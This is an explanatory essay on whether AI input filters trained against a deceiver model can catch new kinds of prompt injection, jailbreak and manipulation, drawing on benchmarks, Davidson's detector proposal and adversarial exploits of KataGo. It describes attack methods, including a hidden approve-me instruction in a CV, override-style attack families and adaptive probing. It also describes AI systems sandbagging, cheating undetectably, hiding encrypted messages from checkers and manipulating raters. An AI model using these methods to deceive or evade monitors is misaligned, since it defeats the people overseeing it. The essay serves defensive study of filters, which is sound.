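# Can an AI filter trained to expect deception catch kinds of deception it was not trained on?

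## What a sceptical filter is and what counts as a new attack

An input filter is a program that reads a message before its recipient acts on it and either passes or blocks it. Spam filters do this for email. Developers now put similar programs in front of large language models, AI systems that read and write text, because a carefully worded message can make a model do things that neither its developer nor its user wanted. A sceptical filter is an input filter trained against a second AI, the deceiver. The deceiver earns a reward for misleading messages that the filter misses, and the filter earns a reward for catching them. The designers hope that the filter learns more than the deceiver's particular tricks, so that it also catches kinds of manipulation that were not in its training.

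The arrangement has a sender, a filter and a protected recipient. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for filters that guard language models, describes the usual form, in which the filter scores one piece of text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The filter has no memory of earlier messages and no access to what the recipient does next. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2*, for example, labels a prompt benign or malicious and does not assess the model's reply. In AI safety terms, such a filter is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and the only question here is whether the message is deceptive. A designer can also let the filter abstain on an unfamiliar message and pass it to a person or a stronger check.

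When the recipient is itself an AI, as it often is, the filter mainly looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses "jailbreak" to mean an input that gets a model past its safety training and draws out a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection plants instructions in material that the model is only supposed to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application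 Security Project, a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row, though recorded incidents remain few.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls prompt injection *direct* when the user is the attacker and *indirect* when the attacker tampers with a document or web page that the model will read. For a filter, the important difference is whom it should protect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, since the user is the adversary. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and still wants the CVs scored, so a defence that drops the task has also failed.

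The recipient can also be a person, and the sender a manipulative AI. A chatbot might nudge its users towards a false belief, or an AI system might mislead the engineer who has to approve its work. Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2022) proposes detectors that would warn the reader when a known manipulation technique is being used. Experiments are harder to run here because finding out whether a person has come to believe something false takes human participants and a lot of time, whereas a program can check immediately whether a model carried out a planted instruction.

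### The training loop

The loop usually starts from a filter that already handles known attacks. For example, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, built one for web agents, which are AI systems that click and type on websites for a user.

In WARD, the deceiver writes first. It receives a web page, the user's task and a goal for the attack, then writes a message that would serve the goal if the agent read it. It also has its earlier attempts on that page, with the filter's verdicts and reasoning, and tricks that worked elsewhere on the same site. It gets up to five tries.

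The filter then reads the page with the message in place and gives its verdict. It can learn from the exchange only if the message is correctly labelled, so labelling is perhaps the most important part of the loop. In WARD, a message is labelled malicious because the deceiver that wrote it had a malicious goal. The deceiver can still produce something harmless, so a third model, the validator, checks that each message pursues its goal and would look plausible on the page, and discards those that fail. Labels can also come from other sources. Davidson's proposal has an AI argue for statements whose truth people have already established. Anthropic starts from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Benchmarks for AI agents can count a message as a successful attack if the agent followed the instructions in it.

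Whichever source the developers choose also limits the filter, because the filter learns to recognise whatever the labelling process marks as deceptive. If a manipulation is so subtle that the validator classifies it as ordinary text, the loop discards it and the filter does not learn from it.

Both sides are then updated. WARD's filter trains on the messages that got past it, with full reward for a correct verdict that also locates the attack and half for a correct verdict alone. Its deceiver improves by consulting its memory. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrains both sides in turn, freezing one model while the other learns. Its defender is the chat model itself, with no separate filter, but the dynamic is the same. The paper compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to tell them from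 real data. After the updates, the cycle starts again with a better filter, and the deceiver has to find a different attack.

Training can go wrong in two ways. First, the filter can learn to block everything, since that catches every attack. To discourage this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into each of the defender's batches and reward helpful answers to them. Second, once the deceiver finds a trick that works, it gains little by finding others. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the variety of their attacks tended to collapse as training went on, and two recent remedies they tried did not fix this. The collapse matters a great deal for a filter meant to catch unfamiliar attacks, because a million messages that all use one trick teach it only about that trick. Another group, He and colleagues, addressed the same problem by giving their simulated attacker an extra reward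 for strategies that its earlier attacks did not already cover.

When training ends, the developers deploy the filter and keep the deceiver in the laboratory.

When developers train a filter on a fixed list of known attacks, no opponent adapts to what the filter has learned. They collect attacks, add harmless messages, and train the filter until it separates the two. The crudest version blocks known bad phrases, and David C warns against it because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Better versions expand the list, as Anthropic does when it generates synthetic prompts from its rules, translates them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues first trained on a fixed collection, then added an adversarial loop because real attackers can watch a filter's behaviour and rewrite their messages to suit. Each new batch in the loop comes from the current filter's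 failures. But the same model writes the deceptive messages in every batch, and the filter may not learn anything beyond that model's patterns and limits.

### Four degrees of novelty

A claim that a filter "generalises to new attacks" can mean at least four things. To separate them, suppose the recruiter's filter has been trained on CVs with a hidden instruction for the scoring model to approve the candidate.

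*A new instance of a known attack.* Another candidate hides the same order in different words. Nearly every evaluation covers this case by training the filter on part of the dataset and testing it on the rest. A careless split can still make the filter look better than it is. Shire and Kim keep every paraphrase of a source message on the same side of the split, because a filter trained on one version of a sentence can more easily classify another.

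An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, and a new family is one left out of the filter's training. For example, instead of a command, the candidate's CV might contain a made-up note implying that the recruiter has already said yes. A filter that learned to look for commands may miss it. Shire and Kim sort attacks on language models into six families: direct orders to disregard earlier instructions, false context, role-play, attempts to extract protected content, instructions inside the data that tools return, and encoded text. These families overlap. A single message can show features of several, and two annotators who independently sorted a sample of 150 attacks agreed on about 81% of them. A researcher who leaves one family out of training therefore has some freedom in deciding what belongs to it, and the filter may still have been trained on similar attacks. The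 distinction still matters, because *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a comparison of 18 defences, found large differences in performance between styles of jailbreak. It also notes that some defences cannot handle new styles because their developers used too narrow a range of known ones.

An attack can use a familiar trick in *a new subject or setting*, such as a hidden instruction in a supplier's bid for a building contract or in a CV written in Portuguese. Statisticians call such a difference between training data and the data in use a distribution shift. It affects harmless messages as much as attacks. For example, the first job application a recruiter's filter receives from a computer security expert will be full of harmless talk about attacks and instructions.

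An attack can be new because someone has fitted it to this filter's particular weaknesses. The candidate applies repeatedly under different names, notes which versions the system rejects, and changes the text until one gets through. The result counts as new even if it belongs to an old family and an old setting.

The distinction between static and adaptive testing applies to that last case. He et al. define a static attacker as someone who prepares the attack beforehand and never queries the target, and an adaptive attacker as someone who watches what the deployed system does and revises the attack. Shire and Kim's benchmark is deliberately static, with attacks drawn from a fixed pool and not revised in response to feedback. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue that static tests are the wrong way to judge a defence, and that testers should change strategy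 to counter the defence's design and devote considerable resources to doing so.

What counts as "adaptive" also depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker can do, know and spend. NIST distinguishes attackers who can only send queries from those who control documents the model reads, and attackers with full knowledge of the system from those with hardly any. Money and patience matter too. Cao and colleagues allow their attacker five attempts per page in training and ten in the test, which makes the test harder than the training, but a determined criminal might try many more times.

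A filter can pass at one of these degrees and fail at the next. One of Shire and Kim's detectors, a small language model that they trained on their own data, caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in computer code. Similarly, a detector with a near-perfect score on held-out messages (above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) still blocked about a third of a set of harmless messages about security topics. That set was built to be difficult, so the result can't be used to predict the rate for ordinary traffic, but the held-out score gave no sign of the problem.

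*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a starker case. The detectors it tests are related to input filters, but they read the record of an AI agent's actions after a session and look for signs that an injection took control. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random hijacked session above a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. One type of detector scored 0.996 when its training and test data both came from a benchmark called AgentDojo. When trained on a different benchmark and tested on AgentDojo, that type and all the other trained detectors did no better than chance, scoring from 0.47 to 0.52. The paper attributes the good scores within each benchmark partly to surface cues, such as fixed attack phrases, that distinguished hijacked sessions from clean ones only in that benchmark.

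He and colleagues tested fitted attacks by comparing static and adaptive attempts on seven defences, including filters, that protected a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. The adaptive runs used only 40 test cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable on them, while the static runs used 420, so the choice of cases may explain some of the gap.

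### Counting the errors

A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that are attacks, also depends on how common attacks are, and in most settings they are rare.

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. That rate is realistic for a good system, since the production version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of real queries. The filter would block about 500 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Suppose also that it detects 95% of familiar attacks and 60% of unfamiliar ones.

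| | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| Attacks blocked | 95 | 60 |
| Attacks that get through | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 500 | about 500 |
| Share of blocked messages that are attacks | 16% | 11% |

The last row comes from a formula that Abbasi and colleagues also use. The numerator is the share of attacks in the traffic times the detection rate. The denominator is that same product plus the share of harmless messages times the false-positive rate. With 95 attacks and 500 harmless messages flagged, the result is 95 out of 595.

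So even a very good filter is wrong about most of what it blocks. Security engineers have known about this problem since Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. Small changes in that rate have large effects. An earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. At that false-positive rate, the imaginary service would block 3,800 harmless messages a day, and its precision would drop to about 2.4%.

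This is often hard to see in published tests, because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform on a more realistic mix. The detector scored a hijacked session above a clean one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or roughly twelve false alerts for every true one.

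The table also shows that when the attacks become unfamiliar, the number that get through rises from 5 to 40. The operator sees only the blocked messages, which fall from 595 to 560, a change that ordinary daily variation could easily hide. The operator therefore gets very little sign that the filter has stopped generalising, which is why held-out tests, on datasets or attack families deliberately kept out of training, are so important.

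The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what the defence was meant to prevent. It can be lower than the share that gets past the filter, because the recipient may resist. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with no filter refused 14% of jailbreak attempts. If the recipient in the example resisted 10 of the 40 unfamiliar attacks that reached it, the attack success rate would be 30%. However, Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once it passes the detector, while He and colleagues require the agent to complete the planted task, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

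Repeated attempts complicate the count further. Cao and colleagues report one success rate per attempt and another per target, where a target counts as a success if any of several attempts worked. The two rates can differ widely. If each new version of a message had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sent 20 versions would get at least one through about 64% of the time. At a 40% chance, someone who sent five would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one version will often block its near copies, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than independent attempts would.

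## Arguments for and against expecting scepticism to generalise

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, written in October 2022, is the fullest statement of the idea. It addresses two dangers. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, so a system that manipulates its raters is rewarded for it. A more capable system might also manipulate people to take control of things its developers never meant it to control. In both cases, someone has to notice the manipulation as it happens. Davidson suggests finding manipulation techniques before systems use them, in a secure laboratory where AI does most of the research. He compares this to "gain of function" work in virology, in which researchers make a virus more dangerous to learn how to defend against it.

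### Davidson's training scheme

Davidson divides the work among three kinds of AI. A persuader, which plays the deceiver, tries to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. An analyser reads the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques it finds. A detector, the equivalent of a sceptical filter, learns to recognise those techniques in new text. The persuader then trains again, this time on people who have the detector's help, and the cycle repeats until no new techniques are found.

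An appendix gives a more detailed version. Researchers would list 500 truths and 500 falsehoods, all controversial or hard to guess, and collect ten justifications for each. A model would compare the two sets of justifications and pick out features more common in those for falsehoods. The detector would learn to spot these features and show the reader how strongly they point to a false claim. In the adversarial rounds that follow, the persuader would learn from every conversation, while the detector would stay fixed for 100 conversations and then learn from the whole batch.

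The detector's warnings are statistical evidence that readers can combine with what they already believe. Suppose that one claim in ten is false, and that a message contains a feature three times as common in arguments for falsehoods as in arguments for truths. The odds that the claim is false rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%. A second feature of the same strength, if independent of the first, would raise it to 50%. But the figure of three holds only for text similar to that on which researchers measured it, and Davidson proposes that people check a random sample of cases to confirm that the new context is similar enough.

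Davidson wants the analyser to describe each technique clearly enough that a person, given time and some help, can check whether a text contains it. This matters for generalisation because people can apply an explicit description ("this argument uses a word in two different senses") to subjects that the researchers never tested, and can see when the detector misapplies it. Davidson also considers opaque detectors, which would learn to separate honest from deceptive AIs using whatever regularities they could find. These might catch manipulation that nobody can describe, but people couldn't check whether they still worked in a new context. A filter that only outputs a score is closer to the opaque kind, so this part of Davidson's argument gives it little support.

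The idea of using one AI to check another's output predates Davidson's proposal. In a 2016 version, one AI solves a problem and a second AI, with more computing power, judges whether a human could have written the answer. Like Davidson's, this pairing resembles a generative adversarial network. It differs from his in that the second AI learns what human answers look like and rejects everything else, so it never needs an example of deception. This could help against superhuman tricks that nobody has seen before. However, it would not catch ordinary human lies, and it would reject any good answer that was beyond human ability.

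A later variant has no human reader. Researchers would collect tasks on which a deceptive answer scores better than an honest one, train a detector on some of them, and penalise the working AI whenever the detector caught it cheating on others. They would then use a further set of tasks, not used to train either model, to test whether the detection carried over. This held-out set is a good feature, but the variant also adds a risk. Davidson's scheme keeps the trained deceiver in the laboratory, whereas here people will use the AI that was trained to avoid the detector, and it might learn to cheat undetectably instead of learning not to cheat.

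### Why the detector might stay ahead

Davidson proposes that developers train one copy of each new generation of AI to manipulate people, teach its techniques to the detector, and release a copy without that training. The released copy would have the same general ability but no practice at manipulation, while the detector would have learned from the trained copy's extensive practice. If the released copy improvised a technique, the detector would probably have seen it already. Davidson notes that the exception would be a technique the released copy invents in use but the trained copy failed to invent even when rewarded for trying.

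If this works, the detector doesn't have to generalise very far, because it could already have been trained on a technique that is new to the world and to the AI using it. Instead, the laboratory search has to find most of the techniques the released AI could think of.

The training examples may not be varied enough, since Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacks lose variety. Davidson suggests rewarding the analyser for new ideas and having it draw on many kinds of material, such as political speeches and debate transcripts. He also says a misaligned persuader might realise what the exercise was for and deliberately perform badly to keep its best techniques out of the detector's training. He considers this a particular risk with superhuman systems.

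The head start also depends on who the adversary is. Davidson's adversary is the developer's own AI, whose training the developer controls. But a criminal attacking a company's filter can train his own model to deceive, and he can practise against the filter if he can send it messages. Against him, the filter has to rely on generalisation or frequent retraining.

Davidson guesses that the approach might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but he doubts that it would work for a system with an IQ of 400. Even a temporary advantage could be valuable if people used the time, with help from the AIs they could still supervise, to find a method that lasts.

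### What deceptions might have in common

The most direct reason to expect generalisation is that there may be far fewer ways to mislead someone than there are misleading messages. A liar has to produce a belief that the evidence doesn't support, so the message has to persuade by other means. Davidson's examples include appeals to emotion and words whose meaning shifts halfway through an argument. A filter that learned to recognise these techniques in messages about taxes could also catch them in messages about vaccines. Davidson also thinks it possible that the best deception techniques are all on the internet already. If so, a detector trained on internet text would leave a deceiver with only the weaker ones.

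Generalisation is more plausible for messages aimed at people than for attacks on language models. An encoded instruction and a false claim that the user has already given permission both get a model to do something it shouldn't, but have little in common as text. They share the attacker's purpose and the effect on the model. A filter would have to infer one of those from the message, which is harder to learn than a list of rhetorical tricks.

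Checking may also be easier than inventing. People can often see a subtle equivocation once someone points it out, even if they would never have come up with it themselves. Davidson's scheme relies on this, because the people in it verify techniques that they could not have discovered. Even if checking is no easier, a defender who is as capable as the attacker and knows the same things can predict that a message will mislead its reader if the attacker can.

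Cryptography provides a counterexample to the strong claim that scepticism generalises to every kind of deception. An AI could encrypt a message with someone's public key and hide the result in the small random variations of an image. A checker without the private key could not tell the message from noise, and making the checker several times more powerful would hardly help. More generally, hiding a meaningful change in a stream of text or images is easier than finding it, because the checker has to consider every change that could have been chosen.

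Manipulation, unlike a secret message, has to work on the recipient, so the recipient must be able to decode it. A filter that reads at least as well as the recipient therefore has access to whatever would do the damage, though it may fail to recognise it. This protection is weaker when a small model filters text for a large one, because the large model may understand a message that the filter can't. There is a mathematical proof along these lines for filters weaker than the model they protect.

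### Symmetric and asymmetric persuasion

Davidson calls a persuasion technique *symmetric* if it can persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and *asymmetric* if it works much better for truths. Emotional appeals are roughly symmetric, while deductive reasoning is asymmetric. A valid argument from true premises can't end in a false conclusion, so someone arguing for a falsehood has to hide a mistake.

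A symmetric technique, one that works equally well for honest and dishonest people, can still be evidence of lying because honest people have other options. If they can prove their point, they often will, so people without proof will be overrepresented among those who resort to emotional appeals. By how much is an empirical question. Many honest charities use emotional appeals, and a filter that treated every one as suspicious would have a high false-positive rate.

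Davidson uses the distinction to predict where the training loop would settle. If the persuader sometimes uses asymmetric techniques when arguing for a truth, the detector will learn to recognise them, because they are such good evidence that the claim is true. Training will then reward the persuader for using them whenever it can and for dropping symmetric techniques, which now raise suspicion. When its assigned claim is false, the persuader has to imitate a sound argument. The outcome depends on whether it can produce imitations faster than the detector can learn to tell them from sound arguments.

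Davidson argues that a persuader would not argue badly for truths just to keep the detector from learning what a good argument looks like. Training rewards each conversation separately, so the persuader would gain nothing by sacrificing one. This argument depends on training producing an AI that cares only about the current reward. It also leaves open whether the persuader would learn to imitate good arguments faster than the detector learned to spot the imitations. Theorists of generative adversarial networks have studied the equilibria of such contests mathematically, but Davidson's argument is informal.

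If the prediction is right, it supports expecting scepticism to generalise. A detector that could recognise sound reasoning wouldn't need to have seen every kind of unsound reasoning, just as a bank clerk who knows genuine notes well can reject a new type of forgery. But this requires sound arguments on the subject to be available and recognisable, and it is not obvious that today's persuasive AI meets that condition. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, points out that conversations with language models can lastingly draw people away from conspiracy theories, and that the same systems can just as easily persuade people to adopt them. That looks like symmetric persuasion. However, the people in those conversations had no detector to help them, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

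### Deception that depends on its context

The first difficulty Davidson sees is that deception may be specific to its setting. An AI trying to slip a vulnerability past the engineer reviewing its code might exploit a peculiarity of a new programming language. No amount of practice at detecting false claims about history would prepare a detector for that. Davidson thinks most of the serious danger may come from such techniques, or from ones people can't understand at all, in which case the approach would achieve very little.

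His answer is to train the filter in conditions similar to those where it will be used. An easy version of the experiment would have AIs argue about science and history with people hired online. A better version would use claims that AIs make in their actual work, such as why a piece of code is written a certain way or whether a safety plan is adequate. It would test these claims on the employees who supervise the AIs. Ideally, the employees would judge them during a normal workday, without knowing that deception was more likely than usual.

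This would be slow, and the employees' time is valuable. A cautious company with a three-month lead over its competitors might not have time for it. The answer also gives up some of the original hope, since it makes training more like use without showing that the filter can catch kinds of deception it was not trained on.

Realistic claims are also harder to label. Davidson proposes investigating a random sample of disputed cases until the truth of each is clear. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one example of manipulation if manipulation occurs in 1% of cases, but under a 10% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. Davidson acknowledges that the sample would probably miss an AI that deceives people only on rare, important occasions.

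Some manipulation exists only in the pattern across many messages. Davidson credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the example of an AI that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. Every statement it makes could be accurate and fair, so a filter that judges messages one at a time would have nothing to detect, however well it generalises. Researchers could instead find the pattern by collecting many of the AI's answers and comparing how it talks about different groups, as they already do in studies of bias.

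### Questions without an answer key

Training a detector on true and false claims requires someone to know which are which. Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems that AI raises, asked whether Davidson's proposal would work for philosophy. Philosophers have no list of established truths to train a detector on, and they don't agree on which kinds of argument are good and which are manipulative. Some ways of misleading people could be unique to philosophical or moral questions. A detector trained on other subjects might miss them, and nobody could train it on these questions directly.

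The best reply is that people already apply habits of reasoning learned on questions with feedback to questions without it. Evolution selected our ancestors for practical success, and the resulting abilities also turned out to be useful for philosophy. Someone who learns to watch for shifting definitions in arguments about measurable things can do the same in an argument about ethics. Davidson's detector would do something similar with the habits that protect people from misleading arguments.

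Dai accepts that this might help, but suspects that philosophical reasoning is partly a different activity from empirical reasoning, so some of what matters would not carry over. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of notes, Dai is more pessimistic, writing that defence against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Judging by comparable fields, Dai thinks this could take at least several decades.

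The objection has little force against a filter that guards an AI agent, because the agent's actions can supply the labels. It is much more serious for a filter meant to protect people's political or moral beliefs, because users would have no independent way to discover a mistake in the labels.

### Manipulation that looks like conversation

Even with a good account of the truth, manipulation and honest discussion may be hard to separate. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to chat with an acquaintance for as long as it takes to convert him to her ideology, and to avoid anything his filter would flag. Each message could be a reasonable remark of the sort friends make when they argue about politics, so it isn't clear what the filter should flag.

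The filter could keep a model of what a friend would normally say and flag departures from it. But people change their minds honestly, and the filter would treat their new opinions as a sign that they had been manipulated. They might learn to keep unexpected conclusions to themselves. In time, moral debate would depend on what the filters predicted people would say, and mistakes in those predictions would be hard to correct because anyone who proposed a correction would look like an attacker.

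A more promising filter would ignore the sender and estimate how the message will affect the reader. The argument from equal ability applies to this kind of filter. Suppose the assistant drafts twenty plausible messages at each turn and sends the one that would move the reader furthest towards the ideology. If the assistant can tell which draft that is, an equally capable filter can tell that the message it receives pushes the reader strongly towards the ideology.

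A simple model shows how this could expose the manipulation. In the model, the push of each draft is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the assistant sends the strongest of twenty drafts, that message will have a push of about 1.9 on average. An honest friend would send a message at least that strong about 3% of the time, so one such message doesn't prove manipulation. After ten messages, the assistant's total would average nearly 19, while an honest friend's would typically lie within about 3 of zero. A filter that keeps a running total would then have very strong evidence of manipulation, but a filter without memory would pass all ten messages because each is only slightly unusual.

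The weak point of this defence is the assumption that honest messages average zero. If the ideology's claims are partly correct, an honest discussion will also move the reader towards them. The filter receives only the messages that are sent, not the nineteen drafts that the assistant discarded, so it may not be able to tell selective persuasion from a good case. Defenders of the approach reply that this should happen only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the reader and his AI don't. That narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because much of what people believe depends on such knowledge.

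### The filter as a target

The arguments so far treat the filter as a judge who may be mistaken, but it is also a machine-learning model, and such models have weaknesses that an opponent can search for. Most AI safety plans use helper models to train or check a main model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that the main model will often be able to exploit such weaknesses in its helpers.

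Its chief evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human and learned largely by playing against itself. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary solely to beat it. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo only to a degree. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it searches 2,048 positions, but a later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

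The result is closely relevant to sceptical filters because a program that plays against itself trains against an opponent that improves as it does, and the deceiver is supposed to provide the same for the filter. The researchers chose Go because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo became very strong against the opponents it met in training, but an opponent that played differently could still beat it. A filter could likewise get excellent results against its own deceiver and still have a weakness that the deceiver never found. However, Go is only one game, and FAR.AI accepts that the result may not hold elsewhere.

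How much this matters depends on how developers use the filter. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when the filter's verdicts are used to train the main model, because training then pushes the model towards whatever fools the filter. It rates the risk as low to medium when the filter only inspects the finished model. Davidson wants detectors both to monitor AIs in use and to reward them for honest persuasion, and the second use is much riskier. Even a final inspection can end up influencing training, because a company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to scrap it after one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, which gives the model several chances to get past the filter by accident.

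Davidson would make collusion and manipulation harder by using many narrow detectors, some too limited to collude with another AI, and by keeping the released model from learning about the newly discovered techniques. Secrecy has limits, though, because attacks often work on models other than the one they were designed for. The Go adversary won about 3% of its games against two other strong programs that it had never played, a low rate but higher than a human professional's. One of the researchers learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat one of those programs himself.

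FAR.AI also describes ways the defender could gain the advantage. A filter that keeps learning after release can correct itself, provided people notice the exploit and respond before it does much damage. Developers can design systems that stay safe when one component fails, which here would mean never basing an important decision on a single filter's verdict. Some contests between attack and defence also end. People broke one cipher after another for centuries, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has survived intense scrutiny. In 2023 FAR.AI put the chance of a comparable solution for machine learning at 20% before AI transforms the world and 45% afterwards, with a 35% chance that none ever arrives. These are the researchers' personal estimates, and a solution only has to prevent catastrophic exploits to count.

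### Manipulation techniques in the wrong hands

A laboratory that found powerful ways to manipulate people would have created something dangerous. Davidson lists the risk that the techniques leak before defences are ready. Leaks are not the only problem, because fraudsters, advertisers and political operatives could themselves use any technique that works without superhuman intelligence. Protecting people might mean explaining the technique to them, and anyone without the training or software to resist it would be exposed.

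Davidson wants techniques that people can understand, so that they can check the detectors' work. This makes theft a greater risk, because a thief could also use a list of those techniques. Opaque detectors would leak less, but people could not check their work, which is the main safeguard against failure in new contexts.

Two points weaken the case against this research. Deception at scale is useful enough that someone will probably develop these techniques anyway, and defenders may prefer to have them first. Humans have also spent a long time deceiving one another and learning to resist, so the simple tricks that work on nearly everyone may already be known. If so, the research would give human manipulators little they don't already have, but it also wouldn't deliver one benefit Davidson hopes for, which is finding a few glaring human weaknesses that are easy to fix.

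### What the evidence has to decide

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure. The argument that the filter stays ahead holds only if the deceiver keeps finding different techniques. Researchers can check this by counting the kinds of attack the deceiver produces, and by testing whether a filter trained against one deceiver also catches messages from another. If it catches only messages from the deceiver it was trained against, it has learned that deceiver's habits.

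If deceptions share a structure, a filter trained against a deceiver should do better than an untrained one on attack families left out of its training. The comparison must hold the false-positive rate fixed. It should also include a filter trained on a fixed list of attacks, to separate the effect of training against a deceiver from the effect of seeing more examples.

The strength of the exploitability argument depends largely on how much effort it takes to find a new hole after developers have patched the last one. If the effort rises steeply with each round, filters may be getting harder to break, as ciphers did. If a modest effort succeeds every time, they are more like KataGo, which still lost to new attacks after being trained against earlier ones. Several of the optimistic arguments also assume that the filter is at least as capable as the attacker or the recipient, but developers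 have a financial reason to use a smaller model.

Researchers could also test, in principle, whether asymmetric persuasion gives honesty an advantage. They could train persuaders against people who have a detector's help and see whether those people become better at telling true claims from false ones or just harder to convince of anything. They could do this for history or computer code, but they could not score the results for ethics, because people disagree about the correct answers.

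## What a discriminator learns from its opponent

The training loop for a sceptical filter is a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to produce realistic images. A GAN's generator makes fakes, and its discriminator estimates the probability that each example is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. They wanted the generator's images, whereas the developer of a filter wants to keep the discriminator. The same mathematics covers both uses and shows exactly which mistakes training penalises.

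### The best discriminator

Let p(x) be the share of honest messages that are of kind x, and q(x) the share of the deceiver's messages that are of that kind. The discriminator gives each kind a score D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the message is honest. It earns log D(x) for an honest message and log(1 − D(x)) for a deceptive one. These logarithms are never positive, so a perfect discriminator earns zero, and confident mistakes are expensive. A score of 0.5 on a deceptive message costs 0.69, while a score of 0.99 costs 4.6. The average earnings from the two sources add up to

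V = sum over all x of [ p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) ]

The discriminator's training pushes V up, and the deceiver's training pushes it down.

Now hold the deceiver fixed and find the best score for one kind of message. The slope of log D is 1/D, and the slope of log(1 − D) is −1/(1 − D). At the highest point of the curve the total slope is zero, so

p/D = q/(1 − D), which gives p(1 − D) = qD, and therefore D = p/(p + q).

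If half the training messages are honest, this is the honest share of messages of that kind. The derivation assumes that the discriminator can set each score separately. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes the same assumption when it sets the problem as an exercise. A real network computes all its scores with the same parameters, so learning about one kind of message also changes its scores on others.

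### Four kinds of message

Suppose the recruiter's filter sorts CVs by their most notable feature. Among honest candidates, 60% send a plain job history and 40% add a glowing reference. The deceiver adds a glowing reference to half of its CVs and a hidden command to the other half. Neither the honest candidates nor the deceiver ever sends a forged note saying the recruiter has already approved the candidate.

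| Kind of CV | Honest source, p | Deceiver, q | Best score, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain job history | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Glowing reference | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Hidden command | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forged approval | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

The score of 0.44 (0.4/0.9) reflects the even mix used in training. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, nearly all CVs with a glowing reference would be honest. A plain job history scores 1 only because this deceiver never lied in one. A later deceiver might, so that score is less safe than it looks.

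The formula does not determine a score for the forged approval. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined for inputs that neither source produces. V stays the same whatever score the filter gives such a CV. A held-out test drawn from the same two sources would therefore not distinguish a filter that blocks every forged approval from one that passes them all. The network will still produce a score, which depends on how it extrapolates. It may block the forged approval if it learned to reject any text addressed to the scoring model, but probably not if it learned only the wording of commands.

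### How detectors extrapolate

Detectors of AI-generated images provide a direct test. The detector is trained on photographs, which represent the honest source, and on images from one generator, which represents the deceiver. It is then tested on images from a different generator, which were not in its training data.

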